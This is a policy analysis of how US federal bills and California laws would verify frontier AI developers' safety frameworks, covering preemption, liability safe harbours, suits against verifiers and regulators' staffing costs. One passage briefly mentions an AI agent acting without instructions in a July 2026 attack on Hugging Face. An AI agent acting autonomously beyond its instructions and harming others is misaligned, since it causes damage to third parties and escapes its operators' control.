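Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California show where AI frameworks might face legal challenges. One blocked parts of a law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. The other blocked a requirement that online businesses assess in writing whether their services could expose children to harmful content. Developers could argue that, like these reports and assessments, statements about the dangers of their own models are matters of opinion.

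The best reply is that a framework mostly states facts about a company's conduct, such as how many attempts a model gets per task, which score triggers stronger safeguards and which committee approves a release. Frameworks also deal with weapons and hacking, whereas both Californian laws required companies to judge lawful speech. A rule requiring a developer to publicly call its model "high risk" would be much harder to defend.

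Confidential filing would be of limited help, since businesses in the second case did not have to publish their assessments. But if a court struck down the duty to publish, a regulator could still verify compliance with a framework that the developer had filed with it. The FRONTIER Act has no clause preserving its other provisions if one is struck down, though courts often preserve them anyway.

### Trade secrets and classified material

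Developers can object that verification risks leaks and that some of the secrets a verifier would see are legally their property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets after promising to keep them confidential. A statute should therefore specify who may see which information, and could let developers require that reviews take place on their premises, as the FRONTIER Act does for compliance audits.

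The FRONTIER Act exempts licensed verifiers' reports and supporting material from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The exemption does not cover the unredacted compliance audits that developers would send the Under Secretary, or their quarterly summaries of risk from models in internal use. The general exemption for confidential business information would probably protect most of this material, but a developer might have to go to court to secure that protection.

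Secrecy rules can also hide a breach. Khan points out that under OpenAI's blueprint a developer would write the report and decide what to remove from it. She recommends that a regulator hold the full version and that someone be able to rule on disputed redactions. The FRONTIER Act would give a regulator the full version of audits and assessments. It expressly provides for rulings on redactions only in licensed verifiers' assessments, where the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide whether a redaction went too far.

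Verifiers may also need classified information from the government. To judge whether a biology threshold is in the right place, for example, they may need to know what foreign weapons programmes can already do. Khan writes that the necessary clearances and sharing arrangements do not exist in usable form, and that creating them could be harder than gathering the intelligence. H.R. 9363 at least provides for classified testing agreements. The FRONTIER Act has no provision for giving verifiers security clearances, so its verifiers would probably have to judge such thresholds from public evidence.

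### Correction and the courts

The FRONTIER Act would give the government a fairly strong power to correct breaches of a safety framework. The attorney general could seek an injunction as well as fines, and a judge could order a developer that had run too few attempts per task to repeat the test properly. Setting a threshold too high does not breach a framework, so an injunction could not correct it unless Congress made verifiers' recommendations binding.

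Developers have a reason to resist binding recommendations, since an official who can rewrite a safety process may end up designing the product. Limits on the power would address most of this concern. The law could require the regulator to identify a specific deficiency, hear the developer's response, and let the developer choose another fix that works as well.

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the securities regulator could not fine people for fraud through its in-house judges, because the defendants had a right to a jury. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by having the attorney general sue in an ordinary court. This means the regulator cannot punish a breach it has found if the attorney general decides not to sue. State attorneys general who opt in could sue instead, but a federal suit over the same violations would put theirs on hold. A lenient federal judgment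 could therefore end the state's case too.

A company also needs a way to challenge the verifier. The Administrative Procedure Act allows lawsuits against "final agency action", such as a rule or a final order, and a report by a private organisation probably does not qualify. A developer wrongly accused of inadequate safeguards would have no obvious way to contest the report before the government acted on it. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to validate the findings but would not have to. Giving the developer a right to request one at its own expense would protect it at little cost to the government.

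### Which state laws would give way

Congress can pair these federal powers with preemption of state law, which has been the most contentious part of the House texts. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* summarizes supporters' argument that one national standard for developing frontier models would reduce fragmentation while states kept most of their authority over how people use AI.

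The June draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. According to a document from Trahan's office cited in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), this would have displaced the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, part of a California law on watermarking AI content, and California's AB 2013, which requires summaries of training data.

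Bullock thought courts would go further. The draft's definition of development included setting training objectives and fine-tuning, so it might also displace a law about finished products if companies could comply only by retraining their models. He cited a 2012 case in which the Supreme Court set aside a Californian ban on selling certain pig meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law governs. On this reading, the draft would have overridden a Texas ban on building systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps state laws on chatbots for children. He was more concerned that it would block stronger laws that states might pass between 2027 and 2029. He liked the draft's federal provisions but judged it harmful overall.

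Others rejected the draft more firmly. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that it would turn the minimum set by state laws into a maximum. The House Democrats' AI commission said it could not be the basis for productive talks, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act narrowed preemption to transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and only where they concern catastrophic risk. It preserves state laws on child protection, the use of AI and government purchasing. The Texas ban would probably survive, as would AB 2013, whose summaries have little to do with catastrophic risk. Bullock had called a similar arrangement, in which states lose only the kinds of rules that the federal law replaces, a very reasonable compromise. But the Act drops the three-year limit, so states would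 lose those powers until Congress changed the law.

States could not enforce laws imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers, though that wording is still open to dispute. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, but California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new.

If the summary is right, preemption has no delayed start, so state duties would end when the bill became law (1 July 2027 in the earlier example), before most of the federal duties began.

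| Duty | State law that would lapse on 1 July 2027 | Federal duty begins |
|---|---|---|
| Report on each new model | California | 1 July 2027 |
| Incident reports | California and New York | By 28 December 2027 |
| Published framework | California and New York | 1 July 2028 |
| Outside compliance audit | Illinois, due to start in 2028 | Hire an auditor by 1 July 2028 |
| Adequacy review by a licensed verifier | None | July 2029, if the first licence takes a year |

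For a year, no law would require a developer to publish a framework or follow it. Illinois's first audit might never happen. The bar on state audits would remain even if the Under Secretary never licensed a verifier.

As with OpenAI's blueprint, Congress could prevent this by delaying preemption, here until each matching federal duty takes effect. Khan thinks published frameworks and model reports would be the easiest part to start quickly, because the companies' existing documents and SB 53 already provide templates, so the overlap could be short. Trahan's revised bill, which would override only weaker state laws, might have the same result, depending on whether a state duty counts as stronger than a federal one that has not yet begun.

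## Certification and its effect on liability

Under the FRONTIER Act, most people harmed by a model could still sue its developer under ordinary state law. Certification is a formal statement, by a government body or someone it has approved, that a developer meets a standard. It could make those suits easier or harder to win. Some legislators have wanted to give certified developers a safe harbour, which would shield them from some liability if they met stated conditions.

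### What a victim has to prove

Most lawsuits against AI developers over harm would probably allege negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. The victim must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused the harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of a state bill, describes two purposes of liability, which are to compensate injured people and to make companies careful through the risk of having to pay.

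Courts have no exact formula for reasonable care, but Judge Learned Hand suggested a useful test in a 1947 case. Under this test, a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden (*B*) is less than the probability of the harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*), or *B* < *P* × *L*. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, the test compares its burden with the reduction in expected harm.

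Following common practice helps a defendant but doesn't rule out liability. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand's court held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though most tugs had none. An AI developer could likewise be held liable even if it tested its models as its rivals did.

A developer sued by victims of an AI-assisted crime could also argue that the criminal caused the harm, or that the developer owed no duty to strangers. Courts have had little opportunity to rule on either argument in cases involving frontier models.

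### One attack under four rules

In the worked example's last case, the developer's model solves 10 hacking tasks. That is below the threshold of 12, but the threshold is too high, and the model could help a hacker break into a small hospital's network. Suppose a verifier checks the developer's compliance, finds that it followed its framework and issues a certificate.

Suppose an attack would cause $50 million in injuries and damage, and the chance of one is 6% a year with ordinary safeguards and 2% with stronger ones, which cost $1 million a year. The stronger safeguards would cut the expected harm from $3 million a year to $1 million, a reduction worth twice their cost. Reasonable care therefore requires them, but the developer's safety framework does not, so the developer keeps its certificate whether or not it adopts them.

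The developer's expected yearly cost is its spending on the safeguards, plus the chance of an attack × the chance that the victims win × $50 million. The victims' chances of winning below are invented, and they allow for juries that sometimes excuse a careless developer or blame a careful one.

| Legal effect of the certificate | Victims' chance of winning, safeguards skipped | Victims' chance, safeguards installed | Developer's cost if it skips them | Developer's cost if it installs them |
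|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 10% | $2.10 million | $1.10 million |
| Evidence of reasonable care | 60% | 5% | $1.80 million | $1.05 million |
| Strong presumption of reasonable care | 30% | 2% | $0.90 million | $1.02 million |
| Full immunity | 0% | 0% | $0 | $1.00 million |

If the certificate has no legal effect, the developer saves $1 million a year by installing the safeguards. If the jury may treat the certificate as evidence of care, the saving falls to $750,000. If the certificate creates a strong presumption of care, the developer instead saves $120,000 a year by skipping the safeguards. If it grants immunity, the developer saves $1 million a year by skipping them, and the victims recover nothing.

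A presumption of care has this effect only if it is hard to rebut. Victims in a negligence case already have to prove carelessness, so a presumption that disappears when they produce some evidence of it adds very little. The figures in the table are based on a law that requires unusually strong proof to rebut the presumption, such as the "clear and convincing evidence" that American courts require for some claims.

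The example leaves out legal fees, insurance and the developer's reputation, any of which could be a reason to install the safeguards anyway. It also assumes that certification requires only a compliance check. If a verifier also reviewed the framework's adequacy and refused to certify the developer without the stronger safeguards, the developer would have to install them to get any legal protection. A strong safe harbour is therefore most dangerous when a developer can qualify by complying with a framework it wrote itself.

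### How SB 813 lost its safe harbour

California considered most of these options in a single bill, SB 813. State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in February 2025 on an unrelated subject, then replaced its contents on 26 March with a scheme for certifying AI. Under *California Senate Bill SB813* (California Legislature, 2025), the attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify models and applications.

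That version made certification an affirmative defence to claims of personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. Such a defence defeats a claim even if the victim proves negligence, so it amounts to the immunity listed in the table. The certificate had to be in force when the injury happened. The bill did not limit the defence to developers, so a company using the model, and perhaps the certifier, could also rely on it.

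The Judiciary Committee's analysis gave the example of a company that deployed certified self-driving software despite noticing serious safety problems. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. The analysis warned that the rule would discourage companies from looking for safety problems, because evidence that they knew about a problem might help prove intentional misconduct.

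McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care, and the committee approved the bill by 10 votes to 0 on 29 April 2025. A victim could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. In the hospital example, expert testimony that a model scoring 10 was already dangerous might well have been enough, so the presumption would have protected the developer much less than the one in the table.

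The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) still described the presumption in May 2025. It appears to have been removed from the bill's operative provisions by January 2026, because the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) mentions it only in a cost estimate written for the earlier version.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no immunity, affirmative defence or presumption. It provides that in a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit's compliance with a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This provision is close to the second row of the table.

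It is doubtful that the new clause counts as liability protection. The Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' group, argued in 2025 that a company could already cite its compliance with good standards as evidence of care. The clause probably makes it harder for a judge to exclude such evidence. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a law-firm article, calls the wording unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

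An audit could also help the victim, because the clause refers to any audit performed, whether or not the developer passed. If the auditor had reported that the developer allowed its model one attempt per hacking task when its framework promised ten, the victim's lawyer would want the jury to see the report.

The clause leaves some uncertainty about which audits qualify. Under the June 2026 version, a state commission would have written standards for assessing AI systems, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The signed law instead requires the state's Government Operations Agency to identify and consider existing standards when it sets criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs). Until the agency identifies those standards, a company cannot be sure that its audit followed "a standard identified" under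 the law.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Office of Senator McNerney describes the scheme as voluntary. No developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability.

### California's auditor registry

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), it requires a public registry of AI auditors and, from 1 January 2029, bars anyone not on the registry from carrying out a "covered AI audit". The term covers assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

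SB 53 makes following a published safety framework a legal duty for large developers, so checking whether a developer complies with its framework seems to qualify as an audit under AB 1405. According to Mondaq, AB 1405 also requires the audit report to state whether the company followed its internal safety standards, what the audit could not establish and how to remedy any deficiencies. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so a victim who sued several years after an audit would have a better chance of finding the evidence.

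The agency can investigate auditors, remove them from the registry and refer cases to the attorney general. Auditors verify a developer's framework only if the developer chooses to hire one.

An executive order of 18 September brought the main deadlines forward to 2027. It also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on whether IVOs should independently verify frontier companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, and whether they should work on site. If California made such checks compulsory, SB 813 would already let the results count in court.

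The FRONTIER Act's preemption of state audit rules might prevent this. California could probably keep a registry that binds only auditors, but probably not a rule requiring developers to hire them.

### What the federal proposals would do

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a different kind of safe harbour in June 2025. Her Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would protect developers from civil suits over errors their products make when professionals such as doctors, lawyers or engineers use them to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish and maintain descriptions of the model and the instructions that shape its behaviour, and tell professionals about its known limitations. The protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

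Under the bill, no outside body would verify the developer's disclosures. A patient injured because a doctor relied on faulty AI advice might be able to sue only the doctor, who would generally know less than the developer about why the model had failed. The bill would not affect the hospital example, because a hacker is not a professional serving a client. The bill will lapse at the end of this Congress unless it passes first.

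OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint supports liability for severe harms with no blanket safe harbour, even though the company might benefit from immunity. The wording leaves room for narrower protection, such as a presumption in favour of developers that pass an audit. Khan criticises the blueprint for offering a single principle without a workable standard. It does not define "severe risk", so a court could not tell which harms the principle covers.

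The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, doesn't give victims a new right to sue a developer that breaks its framework, or give developers a defence based on having passed an assessment. It preserves generally applicable state laws that don't target AI developers, which should include negligence law.

Victims could still use the audits as evidence in a negligence case, since developers would have to publish redacted versions. They could also ask a court to order the developer to hand over the full report, and the bill's freedom-of-information exemption would not prevent such an order.

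A developer might also be liable for what an AI agent does without instructions, as in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Laws against hacking usually require intentional access, so a private victim might find negligence easier to prove. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove carelessness, for example in how the company secured its test environment.

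A certificate covering only the released version of a model would be poor evidence in such a case, because the harm arose during internal testing. SB 813's clause applies to harm from a model's "development, modification, or use", so an audit of internal testing could count. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would strengthen victims' position by treating AI systems as products and creating a federal right to sue over defective ones.

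### When federal approval blocks a lawsuit

If a federal law does not mention victims' suits, a court may have to decide whether approval under the law blocks them. The Supreme Court reached opposite conclusions in two cases on medical products.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst during a heart procedure. The patient argued that its design was defective. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the device after its most rigorous review, which took an average of 1,200 hours per device. The law on medical devices bars states from adding safety "requirements" to the federal ones. The Supreme Court ruled that a jury verdict for the patient would impose such a requirement, so he could not sue over the design. Patients can still sue a manufacturer for breaking the FDA's own rules.

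*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) concerned a musician who lost an arm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a risky way. The FDA had approved the drug's warning label, but a Vermont jury found it inadequate and awarded her more than $6 million. The Supreme Court upheld the award because Congress had not expressly barred such suits over prescription drugs and the company could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA's permission.

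The FRONTIER Act looks more like the drug law. A verifier's assessment would not lock in a model's design, so the developer could add safeguards at any time. The bill also preserves general state laws. However, its preemption clause covers any state "requirement" imposing new obligations on developers concerning risk disclosure, and in *Riegel* the Supreme Court read the same word to include jury verdicts. A developer accused of failing to warn about its model's dangers could argue that the clause bars the claim. Congress could prevent the dispute by adding a sentence stating that an assessment does not bar or limit a claim for damages.

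If Congress instead wanted certification to block suits, the hospital's victims would depend on the exception in *Riegel*. They could sue a developer that ran one attempt per task when its framework promised ten, since that would breach the federal duty to follow the framework, but they could not sue over a threshold that was set too high if the developer had followed it.

### Suing the verifier

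Victims might also sue the verifier that missed the problem, particularly if the developer could not pay. American courts have sometimes allowed such claims. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*. The shoes carried the magazine's seal of approval.

She had relied on the seal, but a hospital's patients would probably never have heard of the verifier. They would need to persuade a court that a company hired to check safety also owes a duty to the people its checks are meant to protect. Courts have accepted this in some cases, particularly where careless work increased the danger.

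The FRONTIER Act would largely close off this route for disasters by making licensed verifiers immune from claims over harm that results when a catastrophic risk of a model they assessed materialises. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from a 2005 law that protects the makers of pandemic vaccines. A verifier that met its obligations and followed the regulations could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct. The plaintiff also could not demand the verifier's documents until the court had considered a request to dismiss the case.

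Property owners could recover nothing from the verifier, even for wilful misconduct. If a cyberattack caused $2 billion in damage but injured no one, the victims could sue only the developer, even if the verifier had deliberately ignored the danger. The bill prohibits verifiers from knowingly misleading the government in their reports, but the penalty clause applies only to developers. A dishonest verifier would probably lose its licence and could face prosecution under general laws on false statements.

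Without this immunity, insurers might refuse to cover a verifier, which might earn a few million dollars from a client whose model could cause billions in damage. Few organisations would then apply for a licence, and the largest developers' duty to retain a verifier begins only after the Under Secretary has licensed one. But immunity from liability for carelessness goes further than this problem requires. Congress could instead cap a verifier's liability at a multiple of its fees, so that it would still lose money if it did the work badly.

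The immunity is also oddly limited to harm above the bill's catastrophic threshold. A verifier whose careless review contributed to 60 deaths would be immune, but it would apparently have no special protection if the same mistake led to a hospital attack that injured ten people. The compliance auditors that large developers must hire every year would have no immunity in either case. It is unclear whether subcontractors would be immune, because the bill extends the verifier's obligations to them but does not mention extending its immunity.

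### Suing the government

If a public institute such as CAISI issued the certificate itself, victims would face a different obstacle, because the federal government is immune from suit unless Congress consents. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows many negligence claims but excludes those based on an official's exercise of discretion.

In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a fire that killed most of the people aboard a Boeing 707. The families and the airline argued that federal regulators had certified the aircraft type even though its lavatory waste bins did not meet fire-safety rules. The regulators had left most of the checking to manufacturers and done spot checks. The Court held that this was a policy choice about how to use limited staff, and that judges could not second-guess it in a negligence suit.

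Four years later, the Court limited this protection in *Berkovitz v. United States*. A baby had contracted polio from an oral vaccine, and his family alleged that officials had licensed it without first receiving test data that the rules required. The Court ruled that officials have no discretion to ignore a specific mandatory instruction, so the family could continue its suit.

An institute's judgement that a threshold of 12 was acceptable would almost certainly be discretionary, as would its decision to rerun only some of a developer's tests. The Under Secretary's finding under the FRONTIER Act that a verifier's testing plan was adequate would almost certainly be discretionary too. A claim like the one in *Berkovitz* might succeed if the office licensed a verifier without receiving the required plan. Even then, the government could point out that the 1946 law also excludes claims based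 on misrepresentation, such as a claim that an official statement wrongly described a product as safe.

The government would be easier to sue if an institute had to follow detailed rules than if it had broad discretion. A legislature could give victims a more reliable source of payment by charging developers a fee for each certificate and putting the money in a compensation fund.

Whether the verifier is immune matters most if the developer is immune too. Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, neither the developer nor the certifier might have had to pay victims of a certified model, and the Judiciary Committee's analysis mentioned the attorney general as potentially the only party left. The FRONTIER Act protects the verifier and probably the government, but victims could still bring claims against the developer.

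### Whether a safe harbour would improve safety

Supporters of safe harbours argue that developers need a reason to submit to verification. According to the March 2025 text of SB 813, reducing litigation risk would encourage investment and "heightened care". Dean Ball made a similar argument that year in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which proposed that developers opt into certification by private bodies under government oversight. In exchange, they would be protected from liability when customers misuse their models.

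The hospital example supports part of this argument. Suppose verification costs $500,000 a year. Without a certificate, the developer's cheapest option is to install the safeguards, at an expected cost of $1.10 million. Verification raises the total to $1.55 million if the certificate counts only as evidence, and to $1.40 million if it creates a strong presumption, so the developer has no financial reason to volunteer in either case. Only immunity makes verification worthwhile, because the developer can then skip the safeguards and pay only the verifier's fee.

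If the verifier insisted on the safeguards, the developer would pay $1.5 million for immunity and would do better to stay out of the scheme. A developer that already takes care would escape little liability, in this case $100,000 a year. Immunity would therefore appeal most to developers that hoped to spend less on safety.

The supporters' case is stronger for very large harms. Suppose an attack would cause $500 million in damage, and a careful developer faces a 2% chance of an attack each year and a 10% chance of losing in court if one occurs. The developer would expect to pay $1 million a year in damages. Immunity would then be worth more than the verifier's fee, so even a careful developer would have a reason to volunteer. It is reasonable to protect a company from mistaken verdicts if it has done what a competent verifier asked.

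California's experience gives only weak evidence about whether developers want the protection. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet opposed the version of the bill that offered a complete defence, mainly because of its vague criteria and limited role for industry. After the defence was removed, TechNet complained that the bill lacked "clear incentives". OpenAI supported the signed version, which offers hardly any protection, while the Business Software Alliance opposed it.

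Opponents argue that immunity removes a developer's reason to keep looking for dangers after certification. In a 2024 article on generative AI and European law, which the Judiciary Committee quoted, Guido Noto La Diega and Leonardo Bezerra wrote that there can be "no AI safety without AI liability". They want victims to be able to get compensation easily, so that developers have strong incentives to build safe systems. Gabriel Weil went further in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), arguing that courts should be able to award punitive damages after smaller accidents that revealed a risk of catastrophe, since nobody could collect damages after the catastrophe itself.

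Weil's argument also shows the limits of liability. In the earlier example, a $20 million safeguard cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, which made it well worth its cost to society. But a developer with only $20 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so the safeguard would reduce its expected loss by just $18 million. The developer would save money by leaving the safeguard out, even if victims were certain to win in court.

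The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that lawsuits work well when companies know more than regulators about the risks and can pay for the harm they cause. Rules work better when companies could not pay or victims might never sue. Frontier AI has features of both situations, since developers know the most about their models but might be unable to pay for the worst outcomes. Shavell's analysis therefore favours using verification and liability together, whereas a full safe harbour would remove liability.

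Legislators can also get developers to accept verification without offering them immunity. They can make it compulsory, as the FRONTIER Act would for the largest companies, or governments can require it of companies that want public contracts. The Judiciary Committee's analysis suggested that the trust of customers and procurement officers might be enough to attract developers to a voluntary scheme.

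A legislature that still wanted to offer some protection from liability could match it to what the verifier had checked. A compliance check would count only as evidence that the developer had followed its framework. A favourable adequacy review could create a stronger presumption in the developer's favour, limited to the risks and the model version the verifier had examined. The developer would lose the presumption if it had withheld relevant records or ignored the verifier's recommendations.

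## Staff, money and the choice between in-house and delegated checks

Verifying that developers follow their safety frameworks takes qualified staff and money to pay them. The American bills differ widely on both. CAISI, which would do much of the work under some of the bills, lost two directors between April and July 2026.

### What the bills would pay for

CAISI gets $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That implies roughly $80 million for UK AISI. In 2025, UK AISI reported that it had more than 100 technical staff. If a specialist costs about $400,000 a year, including benefits, support staff and secure offices, CAISI's entire budget would pay for 25 specialists.

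H.R. 9363, the bill the House Science Committee approved in June, would authorise $20 million for the centre in each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation does not supply money, so Congress would still have to fund the centre in its annual spending laws, and could keep providing $10 million.

The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the ordinary federal pay rules, at no more than the vice president's salary, which was about $290,000 in 2025. Fifteen people at that rate would cost about $4.35 million before benefits, more than a fifth of the budget. The cap of 15 covers all appointments "under this subsection", which also contains the Secretary's general power to hire staff for the centre. Read literally, it would limit the centre to 15 employees in total, though the drafters presumably meant to limit only the specially paid experts.

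The Great American AI Act draft would have authorised far more money for CAISI, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. It would also have let CAISI charge fees to licensed verifiers and large developers, and pay technical experts above the General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal office workers.

The FRONTIER Act authorises no money. It creates the Under Secretary for AI Security in a single line of its definitions, with no section setting up an office, no special hiring power and only a narrow right to charge fees. Its lead sponsor, Obernolte, is also the lead sponsor of H.R. 9363, which would fund a centre that cannot regulate. Neither bill would fund the Under Secretary's office, which would have regulatory power. The sponsors may have planned to add money later, since the bill was new when the summer recess began.

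Even generous pay rules would leave a pay gap, because senior researchers at leading AI companies can earn several times the vice president's salary. OpenAI suggests giving CAISI hiring powers like those of CHIPS for America, the federal programme that subsidises chip factories, and letting outside experts serve temporarily. Khan replies that such powers speed up hiring but do not close the pay gap. Temporary postings would help more, because people may accept lower pay for a year or two, but those people may have divided loyalties.

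### The departures from CAISI

Collin Burns, the first of the year's two directors, was director for less than a week in April. The White House had him removed after realising he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time.

Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over that month and resigned in July. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that the administration gave no reason, but a Commerce Department official indicated that the appointment had been interim from the start, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head while he looked for a permanent one, and he was still in the role in November.

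The centre may lose more of its senior people. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report in The Information that the administration was planning in October to move three of the centre's officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. The report is based on unnamed officials, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department was immediately available to comment.

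Some people see an advantage in this because a centre closer to the president might have more influence and perhaps more money, the AP reports. But in July the White House left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across agencies, although the Commerce Department took part. A small office can lose much of its expertise when a few people leave, and a law that doubled its budget would not necessarily bring them back.

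### Whether government could do the work itself

Khan questions the assumption, shared by OpenAI and the House drafters, that private organisations should do much of the checking. Governments usually rely on outside assessors when they have too many companies to assess themselves. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States, few enough for a government team to assess directly. She thinks government assessment could be faster than building a private assessment industry, and more independent, because the developer would not be paying its assessor. She accepts that a mixed system would be reasonable if the number of models and internal deployments grew.

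A rough calculation helps test her argument. Its figures are illustrative, and nobody has yet measured how long these reviews take. It assumes five developers and staff who each spend 40 weeks a year on reviews and the rest on leave, training and administration. At $400,000 a year per person, each week of review work costs $10,000. The workload in person-weeks is the number of developers × reviews per developer each year × person-weeks per review.

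| Work | Calculation | Person-weeks a year | Staff | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance checks | 5 developers × 1 review × 40 weeks | 200 | 5 | $2 million |
| Model testing, including threshold checks | 5 developers × 4 models × 100 weeks | 2,000 | 50 | $20 million |
| Adequacy reviews | 5 developers × 2 reviews × 60 weeks | 600 | 15 | $6 million |
| All three | | 2,800 | 70 | $28 million |

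A compliance check of 40 person-weeks would occupy a team of five for eight weeks, which should be enough to read test logs and committee papers and interview staff. Testing a model takes longer because the evaluators have to build new tests and work hard to draw out its abilities. The table excludes the costs of computing and of writing regulations.

The same costs can be set against each budget.

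| Annual budget | Compliance checks alone | With model testing | With adequacy reviews too |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI now, $10 million | 20% | 220% | 280% |
| H.R. 9363, $20 million | 10% | 110% | 140% |
| Great American AI Act draft, $100 million | 2% | 22% | 28% |
| UK AISI, about $80 million | 3% | 28% | 35% |

On these assumptions, even CAISI's present budget would cover compliance checks of every leading American developer. The centre would mainly need different staff, because an auditor who can tell whether a log is complete is more useful for this work than another machine-learning engineer. Money is therefore a weak reason to delegate the checks while there are so few developers.

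Model testing is much harder to afford. It would use H.R. 9363's entire $20 million, leaving nothing for compliance checks, research, standards work or testing of Chinese models. The 15 specially paid experts could test six of the 20 models each year if they did nothing else. The June draft's budget would have easily covered testing for five developers, and UK AISI could probably afford it too, though it would use more than a third of its money.

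The result depends heavily on the number of models. If twelve developers release eight models each, the total rises to 11,520 person-weeks, or 288 staff and about $115 million a year, which is more than the June draft offered. A hundred person-weeks per model may also be too few for AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the AP that testers used to look only at the final answer, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, but now have to examine every step because an agent can make a serious mistake on the way to a correct result.

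Developers could pay for the work through fees set by law. Split equally among five developers, $28 million comes to $5.6 million each, or about a third of 1% of average annual revenue for a company just reaching the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Because the government would set the fee and choose the reviewer, developers could not pick a lenient reviewer. Congress would have to let the agency keep and spend the fees.

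### Which checks suit a private verifier

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues studied how nine existing inspection systems divide the work between public bodies and private auditors. The cases are mostly American and include aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, radio devices, medical software and the accounts of public companies. For each, they asked who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

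Their first step is to ask how critical an audit is. Four things make it more critical:

- uncertainty about the risk
- the harm it could do to outsiders
- the cost of verifying a company's claims
- the sensitivity of the information involved

They turned these into rough measures. They measured uncertainty, for example, by the length of the relevant international standards and the share of them still being written. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where audits were more critical and a few companies dominated the market. In nuclear cybersecurity, officials help collect the evidence and then judge it themselves. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only check the auditors.

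The second step is to assess efficiency, meaning who has the staff, skills and access to do the work, or could acquire them most cheaply. Private firms have the advantage when many audits are needed. The third step is to assign the work to the auditors best suited to it. One option is for the government to appoint a private auditor, which uses private expertise without letting the company choose who audits it.

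Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take a direct part in the most sensitive evaluations of advanced AI, where testers see inside the model or use extensive tools to draw out its abilities. They suggest a team of officials, publicly appointed experts and senior people from the developer. Private firms under public supervision could handle simpler tests, security audits and governance audits. Governance audits examine documents on risk thresholds, safeguards and responsibilities, so they are the closest thing in the paper to a compliance check.

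They estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of audit staff, similar to the numbers in nuclear safety and the life sciences. They call this a first, simplistic estimate and acknowledge that the number of audits an industry needs does not necessarily correspond to its size. The calculation above gives 70 staff for five developers and 288 for twelve, so hundreds of staff is plausible for a larger industry but looks high for the current one.

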